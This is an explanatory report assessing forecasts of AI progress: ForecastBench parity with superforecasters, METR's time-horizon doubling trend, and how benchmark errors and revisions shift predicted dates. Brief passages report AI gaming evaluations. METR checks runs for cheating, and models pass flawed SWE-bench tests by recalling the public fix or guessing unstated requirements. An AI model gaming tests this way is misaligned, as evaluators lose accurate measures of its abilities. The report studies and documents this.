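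Dominus then calculated that submitting the market price in the prompt would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, and that even the more accurate price on the due date would score only 72.3. Cassi scored 76.6, well above both, so copying market prices alone cannot explain its score. The superforecasters had also seen a market price for each market question they answered, and some had used these prices in their reasoning. A newer system with web access, however, might also find a more recent price.

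Market prices still help weaker systems a great deal. The institute's basic models scored 68.1 on market questions when given the prices, compared with 51.5 without them, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. Even the higher score was below what they would have scored by copying the prices.

Even Cassi's advantage over the market is uncertain. Dominus tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, against the market price given in the prompt. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better than the price and 442 were significantly worse. Cassi and the superforecasters did beat the price when tested separately. Their intervals overlapped heavily, so the data support a tie between the two more strongly than a win for either.

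The institute had itself disclosed the copying in October 2025. It also maintained a separate leaderboard for models without market prices. It told Dominus that it uses the price on the due date to measure difficulty because tournament systems have tools that could find that price. It also said it planned to retire the leaderboard without prices, which would make progress in unaided models harder to follow.

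### Comparisons with new human forecasts

Metaculus runs a separate comparison in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. The AI team trailed the professionals by 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that the summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

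This result is the best available answer to the objection about old human scores, because AI came close to top forecasters in the same months even when the humans were making new predictions. It does not replicate ForecastBench, because Metaculus uses different questions, including numerical and multiple-choice ones. Metaculus had also extrapolated its own trend for AI systems without elaborate additions to parity in about June 2027, a prediction that is still unresolved.

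Contests between individual forecasters also became close. Humans took the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup and an AI came third, after which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged the best people and systems too close to separate. On 20 August 2026, AI systems held three of the top five places in the summer contest, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Each contest has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the rankings.

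The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and had apparently published no results by early December. If people and current systems answer the same questions at the same time, the institute can compare them directly instead of through older models. It will also have a new human score, which may differ from the 2024 score. Good Judgment expects the round to repeat the old flaws unless superforecasters can work in teams and update their forecasts. A clear human win would make the claim of parity much harder to defend, though it would not show who was ahead on July's questions at the time.

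### Whether the date held

The table grades the October 2025 forecast under several definitions of parity. A plus sign means the predicted date was too early.

| Definition of parity | Predicted | Reached | Error | Share of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset questions | June 2026 | May 2026 | −1 month | 13% |
| Market questions, better AI score | March 2026 | 29 June 2026 | +3 months | 60% |
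| Overall, statistically indistinguishable | November 2026 | By July 2026 | −4 months | 31% |
| Overall, AI score equal or better | November 2026 | No crossing announced by early December | – | – |
| Overall, models without tools | November 2026 | No crossing announced by early December | – | – |
| Overall, against new superforecaster forecasts | November 2026 | Results not yet published | – | – |

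All three parity dates so far fall within their published 95% intervals, so the forecasts count as successes under the usual rule for forecasts with a stated range. The test was not demanding, because the overall interval was just over two years wide for a date 13 months away. The overall forecast narrowly misses the 30% standard if judged only by its central date. If parity requires an equal overall score, the predicted month has only just passed and the interval runs for another year.

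The January revision improved the forecast for market questions, moving it from three months too early to two months too late. The March revision made the overall forecast worse by moving parity to March or May 2027. Four months later, the institute reported that AI had probably reached parity, which made the revised forecast eight to ten months too late. That error is about 70% of the 12 to 14 months between the revision and the predicted dates.

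## Has the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete held?

The length of tasks AI can complete has kept growing exponentially, but almost twice as fast as METR's main forecast assumed. In March 2025 METR found a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month in mid-2029. METR's November 2026 update found a doubling time of 3.6 months, which moves the date to about mid-2027. Both dates apply mainly to self-contained software tasks. In AI companies' records of their own research work, the tasks that models complete reliably are far shorter.

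### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people to complete. For its original suite of 170 tasks, it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. The easiest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took about an hour, and the longest task took 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so one very slow attempt affects it less than it would an ordinary average. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that lacked human timings.

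AI agents then attempt each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. On RE-Bench, the threshold for a pass is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β controls how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

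*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, the logistic slope β is about 0.86. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would then succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks, 23% of eight-hour tasks and about 2% of month-long tasks.

Actual results are less smooth than the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

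### Why a month of work is the threshold

METR's forecast used a threshold of 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. This is a convenient stand-in for expert-level work because the eight-hour tasks in METR's suite are already valuable software projects, and month-long ones would include much of what companies hire experienced engineers to build.

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, and there is no human score for AI to match. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR used only the successful ones to set the times. An AI that completed half of all month-long tasks might therefore be better or worse than the people who attempted them, so reaching that level would not strictly be parity.

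The contractors who set the times also knew little about the projects beforehand. When METR tested a small set of real changes to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the staff's. A month of work for a maintainer could therefore correspond to many months on METR's scale.

Stricter thresholds delay the predicted date. Requiring 80% success adds 2.0 to 2.6 doublings, or 14 to 18 months if task length doubles every seven months and 7 to 9 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. Using the maintainers' working month adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 29 months at the slower rate and 8 to 15 at the faster one.

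### The March 2025 forecast

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) announced the seven-month doubling time, based on six years of models. The best model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 with a horizon of about one hour. Going from one hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings, so the one-month horizon would arrive in:

- mid-2029 at seven months per doubling
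- August 2027 at four months
- May 2027 at 3.6 months

In a version of its paper updated to include OpenAI's o3, METR forecast that AI would be able to complete month-long software tasks sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The paper summarised this as AI automating many such tasks within five years, if the results carried over to real work.

The paper also contained signs of faster growth. Models from 2024 alone had a doubling time of 143 days, or 4.7 months. At that rate, models would reach the one-month horizon in January 2028, before the published range begins. On SWE-bench Verified, the same method gave a doubling time of about 70 days, although METR suspected that the human times for that benchmark's easier tasks were too low. o3 was also significantly above the long-run line. METR noted that the trend might have accelerated but based its main forecast on the longer record. That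 was reasonable, since, according to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, only six data points supported the faster rate.

The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the seven-month line would reach 167 hours about 23 months later. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would move the date 22 months earlier. METR had more confidence in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because a suite that is too easy or too hard shifts all the horizons together.

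*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later supported that confidence. It allowed for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that factor would move the predicted date by only about four months.

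ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would have grown faster than METR measured.

### The 2025 models and Time Horizon 1.1

The first results after the forecast showed only a modest acceleration. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the previous record as one hour and 50 minutes, for xAI's Grok 4, and o3's horizon as one hour and 32 minutes. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, only five more than the previous best.

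Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought the task length to eight hours by August. Companies did greatly expand reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that was supposed to cause this acceleration, but the gains were incremental.

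In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11% to 320 minutes, while those of two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for recent models made the recent trend steeper, although the growth rate since 2019 hardly changed.

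The table converts METR's old and new doubling times into dates for a 167-hour horizon, starting each time from one hour in February 2025.

| Models used for the trend | Original suite | Date | Time Horizon 1.1 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2029 | 197 days | February 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | June 2028 | 131 days | October 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | May 2027 | 89 days | December 2026 |

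On the same suite, the predicted date moved by more than two years depending on which models the forecaster included. A trend fitted only to recent models picks up a real acceleration sooner, but it uses fewer models, so one unusual release can change it a lot. The fastest rate overestimated progress, as the task lengths in METR's November results were still well short of a month.

The new suite made estimates for the best models more precise, but they remained very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Timing people on more long tasks would take a lot of work, since the 2,529 hours of human work behind METR's original paper would cover only 15 attempts at a month-long task.

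The next table compares measured horizons with trend lines that start at one hour in February 2025 and double every seven months or every four months. The last measurement comes from METR's newer suite. Its date is when it was reported, so the models may have reached that level somewhat earlier.

| Model | Date | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 2.0 hours |
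| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | About 12 hours |
| Best models in METR's update | November 2026 | 8 hours | 37 hours | About 40 hours |

By November 2025 the seven-month line was clearly too slow. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.5, 2.8 hours, was above what that line predicted. The four-month line was much closer throughout. Its largest gap was for Opus 4.6, where the measurement was imprecise, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

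### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the figure because growth might have sped up.

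In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than double its horizon. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

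The best models reached about 40 hours in November, so Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of December was too low, and the March revision to 100 hours looks too high. At a doubling every 3.6 months, AI would have passed 24 hours around the start of September, about four months earlier than forecast, and would pass 100 hours in about April 2027, three or four months later than forecast. The revision would then be about as far off as the original. A stronger model could still change the result before the end of December.

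Cotra also questioned whether the scale makes sense for very long tasks. People can rarely divide an hour of debugging among several workers, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is much easier to break into parts, and a year-long one almost always has separate milestones. If this is generally true, AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by dividing up the work.

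Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months. But AI agents had already built a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), jobs that would take a person weeks or months. These tasks had unusually precise specifications, and Cotra thought horizons for such work were already above 100 hours in March 2026. AI may therefore reach the month-long threshold at different dates for precisely specified software and for ordinary projects.

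METR's rules exclude the simplest form of this problem by counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as repeated one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. The rules do not settle how to count a large project that a manager could divide into fairly independent parts, and most month-long software projects are probably like this.

### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 METR's suite had few tasks left that the best models could not complete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, gives new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks.

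*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with just over threefold at the original rate. *metr time horizons now 10x year* had predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. By November there was little sign of a slowdown. The 3.6-month doubling time is longer than the 89 days in Time Horizon 1.1, but the tasks differ, so the comparison does not establish that growth has slowed.

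Some news reports made the trend look steadier than it was. Both Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the original plot's doubling time as about four months, but METR's announcement had given seven. Readers would conclude that the first forecast had been almost exactly right, when growth had been much faster than forecast.

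From 40 hours in November 2026, the time horizon has to double another 2.1 times to reach 167 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, it would get there in early July 2027, or somewhat sooner if counted from the models' release dates. The mid-2029 forecast would then be about two years too late, an error equal to 46% of its lead time, and AI would cross the threshold about a year before METR's published range begins. The forecast would still be right if the doubling time lengthened to a year or more.

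Even if the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, grows steadily, the difficulty of those tasks may not grow as steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, linked the gap to training by reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted there, welcomed the new tests and found the results unsurprising,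 but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

These results limit what forecasters can conclude from the one-month date. Choosing a research question or recognising a useful experiment is a large part of expert work, and a horizon measured on checkable tasks gives little information about either. The judgement tests are also too new to have a trend, so forecasters cannot yet extrapolate a date from them.

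### How the trend compares with real work

The METR plot has become one of the best-known charts in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects that reading because its tasks come from a few technical fields and have clear measures of success. Agents also did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

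In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used internal records from OpenAI and Google to compare the length of research tasks that models completed there with 80% success against the length METR's trend would suggest. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the trend gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one. Those ratios imply task lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam matched the models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

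Naam took the 26.7 hours from an extrapolation that converts Epoch AI's capability index into task length, not from a METR measurement. If the working week METR reported is its usual 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter, the 80% figure would be about 7 to 10 hours. That is still 33 to 50 times the OpenAI figure, so the conversion explains only part of the larger ratio.

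OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) partly supports Naam. It reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's success rates therefore overstate what its agents could have done without help, which is how METR tests agents.

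The same document announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon at 80% success, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI did not require it to succeed that often. High-level planning also remained a very small part of what agents produced. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) again described agents' performance as uneven, and Faisal reported that it acknowledged the same weakness in judgement that METR had found.

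OpenAI's data are also less exact than METR's. An AI classifier labeled each task a success or failure, and the analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take. METR timed people on many of its tasks and has reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

Naam's post responds to three objections, including that Epoch AI's index may be a poor basis for the comparison, which the calculation above partly supports, and that some real requests may be impossible, for example because the necessary data do not exist. Impossible requests could greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the logistic curve used earlier, its 80% horizon would then be one twenty-fifth of its 50% horizon instead of one fifth. If more than 20% were impossible,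 no model could have an 80% horizon. A comparison at 50% success would be less sensitive to this problem.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, which outsiders cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. According to Newsroom America, the assessment suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. Even if that is correct, it does not show how long a task Anthropic's models can complete, and METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

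The disagreement about growth is more important, because a constant gap would only delay the date. A 33-fold gap would delay it by about 18 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October 2026. If so, the delay is getting longer.

METR's 2025 paper found the opposite pattern on its own tasks. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, with features such as limited resources or a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam's evidence is more relevant because it comes from real work and much newer models, but it covers only about four months, enough for little more than one doubling at METR's rate. OpenAI also reported that its researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks over time. If requests of the same length were also becoming harder, the internal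 horizon would understate how much the models had improved.

A 12-minute horizon would have to double 9.7 times to reach 167 hours. Starting in September 2026, it would get there in about August 2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in about May 2032 if it doubled every seven months. These dates are for 80% success on real research tasks, a much stricter threshold than the one in METR's forecast.

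## What happens to a predicted date when a benchmark saturates or is revised?

Saturation can delay or prevent a predicted crossing when wrong official answers keep scores below the threshold. It can also leave a benchmark with too few hard tasks to measure the best systems, which makes any date based on it less certain. A revision can turn a missed forecast into a correct one. In October 2025, Epoch AI projected that AI would score 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. That score was probably impossible on the version then in use, because about 42% of the problems contained errors. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026, and the best model scored 87% on its main set of problems.

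### How wrong answers create a ceiling

If 8% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 92%. Suppose the human baseline is 95%, because examiners marked people's answers by hand and didn't repeat the errors. An AI system could then be better than people on every question and still never reach the baseline.

Take the invented benchmark used earlier, on which AI scored 40% a year ago and 55% today. A forecaster who knows the ceiling c can replace the usual logit with

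ln(p / (c − p))

which grows without limit as the score p approaches c. With a ceiling of 0.92, the two scores become −0.262 and 0.396, so the slope is 0.659 a year. The table compares the dates from this curve with those from an ordinary logit line. A sound question is one whose official answer is right.

| Human baseline | Forecast that ignores the errors | Published score reaches the baseline | AI matches people on the sound questions |
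|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 years | 5.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 95% | 4.5 years | Never | 3.9 years |

With the 95% baseline, AI would match people after 3.9 years, but its published score would then be only 87.4%. With the 90% baseline, the published score does cross the baseline, but almost two years later than forecast, because AI has to answer nearly 98% of the sound questions correctly to get there. If examiners had marked people against the same faulty answers, the errors would have lowered both scores, and most of the problem would disappear.

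According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, contain errors. A model therefore can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. The expert figure of 89.8% is below that limit, but reaching it requires right answers to about 96% of the sound questions. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. OpenAI's GPT models took about two years to gain the last 3.4 points to the expert figure, although the best score had risen by nearly 19 points between June 2022 and June 2023.

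Other companies' models may have crossed the threshold sooner, but an exact date would mean little. Lee notes that frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range narrow enough for the differences to be noise.

### What happens when the hard tasks run out

As a benchmark nears saturation, scores on an ordinary test bunch together below the ceiling, while time horizon estimates quickly become more uncertain. To estimate a model's horizon, testers need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes. If it completes nearly everything, the results give a lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit.

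METR had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours had an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the difference between 8 and 20 hours shifts a predicted date by nearly five months, and the full interval shifts it by about 13. Harder tasks would help but are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

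The problem was worse when researchers tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on Think Fast, a suite of 37 benchmarks. The suite measures a model's time horizon when it answers without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, up from four for the earlier GPT-5.5.

The researchers based their main estimate on the 31 benchmarks with very short answers. The best-fitting curve gave Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the median over random resamples of the data was 7.2 hours. Astra failed so few long tasks that the curve was nearly flat, so small changes in the data moved its 50% point a long way. To stabilize the estimate, the researchers added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The best-fitting curve then gave a horizon of 19 minutes.

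They also varied the number and length of the invented tasks. Each estimate in the table is the median over resamples, except the last, which comes from a single fit.

| Data used | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real benchmarks only | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One invented benchmark, 32-hour tasks | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three invented benchmarks, 4 to 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
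| Ten invented benchmarks, 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| Twenty invented benchmarks, starting at 1 hour | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |
| Real benchmarks without the saturated ones | 9 minutes | – |

The researchers concluded that the horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. They thought zero was a reasonable score for very long tasks because Astra still did badly on some short puzzles, such as sudoku. A critic replied that Astra might well complete half of new tasks lasting two to four hours, and that the results supported only a lower limit of about eight minutes. The critic seems right about the upper limit, which comes almost entirely from the invented failures on the very long tasks.

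A trend line through these results would be close to useless. GPT-5.5's horizon on the suite was 3 minutes. The single fits imply that horizons doubled 1.6, 2.6 or 5.6 times between GPT-5.5 and Astra, depending on whether one removes the saturated benchmarks, adds the ten invented ones or uses the real data unchanged. The highest growth rate is 3.5 times the lowest, even though Astra's answers are the same in each case.

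### How corrections changed FrontierMath

Forecasters seldom know how many of a benchmark's answers are wrong. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported an original estimate that 7% of the benchmark's problems had errors, with known uncorrected errors in only 2%. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that the June revision corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12.

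FrontierMath has a main set of problems, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of research-level ones, Tier 4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and *GPT‑5.6* (2026) report scores for GPT-5.5 on both versions.

| GPT-5.5's score on | Original version | Corrected version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 51.7% | 85.3% | +33.6 points |
| Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% | +37.1 points |

Differences in OpenAI's test setup could explain a little of the change, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also found that all scores were higher. The ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

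Epoch AI's projection of 70% referred to Tiers 1–3. Only about 57% of the original problems were sound, so a model would have needed to get credit on dozens of faulty ones to reach 70%. On the corrected version, Fable 5 passed 70% before the end of June, within the predicted period. The projection was about the original benchmark, so a strict grader would call it a miss, but someone interested in mathematical ability could reasonably call it a success.

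The survey forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, by contrast, was almost exactly right, but both the forecast and the result of 40.7% used the faulty version of the benchmark. If correcting the benchmark had raised that result by the same proportion as it later raised GPT-5.5's score, the result would have been about 67%. The respondents therefore probably underestimated how well AI could do the mathematics.

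The errors also affected a more careful forecast. In October 2025 Epoch AI pooled runs from many models, which together had solved 57% of the Tiers 1–3 problems. It guessed that endless repetition would raise this to no more than 70%, allowed for errors in another 10%, and concluded that the remaining 20% or so were probably out of reach for current models. The later audit found errors in 43% of the set, the same as the share that no model had solved. Models had probably solved some of the faulty problems too, but errors may still explain much of the apparent mathematical difficulty.

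Smaller changes had already affected the series. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens to work with. In an earlier experiment, the same increase had raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both, which added about four percentage points to its score, while the earlier GPT-5 Pro got credit for only one. This made progress between the two models look slightly faster.

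Joining the old and new scores into one line greatly exaggerates progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98%. That is about 63 points above GPT-5.5's original 35.4%, but 37 of those points came from the revision.

### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a revision of SWE-bench, made in 2024 when software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out.

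If nobody could solve those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. This could explain why progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It also suggests that more of the benchmark was faulty than the 5–10% Epoch AI had estimated.

Yet Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026. Even if it solved all 418 other problems, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed ones. A model can sometimes pass a flawed problem by guessing the missing requirement from the surrounding code, or by recalling the original fix, which is public. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that appeared in the software's later release notes but not in the problem.

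These flaws therefore made high scores harder to reach but still possible. By contrast, when a mathematics benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model is very unlikely to match it by accident. The flaws also complicate the most accurate forecast for a coding benchmark, which predicted a score of 90% around March 2026. The date was almost right, but a model had to pass at least 32 of the flawed problems to reach 90%, so by then the score partly measured how well models guessed or remembered what the tests required.

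OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers identified 249. Some tests are so strict that they reject good solutions, which lowers scores. But the engineers judged that the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks was a test that checked too little, which can raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. A forecaster therefore can't correct for these errors by lowering the assumed maximum score.

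### OSWorld's changing tasks

The revision of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, makes the actual date of parity uncertain, because the human score of 72.36% comes from the original version and recent AI scores come from OSWorld-Verified. AI first passed the human score by less than the value of one task. If the revision made the benchmark even slightly easier, AI had not reached parity on the original by then, and if it made the benchmark harder, AI may have reached parity earlier. Resolving this would require scores for the same systems on both versions, or a new human score on the revised one.

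OSWorld 2.0 changed the benchmark much more. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified and, in a later announcement, 47.5% on OSWorld 2.0. Measured against the old human figure, the model is six points above people on OSWorld-Verified and 25 points below them on OSWorld 2.0. The second comparison is meaningless because the human figure was not measured on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks.

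### Converting scores between versions

If enough systems have taken both versions of a benchmark, a forecaster can estimate how the scores correspond. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public data up to August 2026 using a linking equation:

g(new score) = α + β·g(old score) + ε

Here g is the chosen scale, such as the logit, and ε is the remaining error. The constant α shifts every score by the same amount. The slope β scales the differences between systems, so they stay the same size on the new version if β is 1 and become 20% larger if β is 1.2.

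A change in β need not change the predicted date. Suppose the trend is a straight line on scale g and the linking equation holds exactly. If the forecaster also converts the threshold to the new version's scale, the revision multiplies both the remaining gap and the yearly gain by β, so the time to parity stays the same. But people often update the scores without converting the threshold, as with the 70% projection for FrontierMath and the human score on OSWorld.

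For seven systems that METR measured on both versions of its task suite, Costa found a slope of β = 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. It makes sense to keep METR's threshold of 167 hours fixed, because it represents an actual amount of work. The steeper trend then makes the predicted date earlier. Dividing the old doubling time for models since 2023, 165 days, by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR found on its new suite.

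Leaving out any one of the seven systems gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system is responsible for the result. But Costa's method treats the old measurements as exact, which usually makes the estimated slope too small.

The answer is less settled for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Costa compared six systems on four scales, including the probit scale, which resembles the logit scale but uses the normal distribution to stretch out high and low scores.

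| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit | 1.043 |
| Linear | 1.312 |
| Logarithmic | 1.984 |

On the logit scale, changing the benchmark seems to have shifted all the scores without altering the pace of progress. On the linear scale, progress across the same six systems appears 31% faster on MMLU-Pro. Percentages have limits at 0 and 100, which favours the logit and probit scales, but Costa warns that this does not prove either is correct. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, more demanding reasoning and different answer options, so it may not measure quite the same ability.

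Both comparisons include too few systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in slope smaller than about 25%. If a forecast puts parity two years away and the threshold stays fixed, a slope 25% steeper would bring the date forward by nearly five months. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change, which would shift the date by about two months, would require 31 systems common to METR's suites and 23 common to MMLU and MMLU-Pro. These estimates assume that the new systems' scores would be as noisy and as spread out as the old ones. Choosing systems from across the whole range of scores could reduce the number needed.

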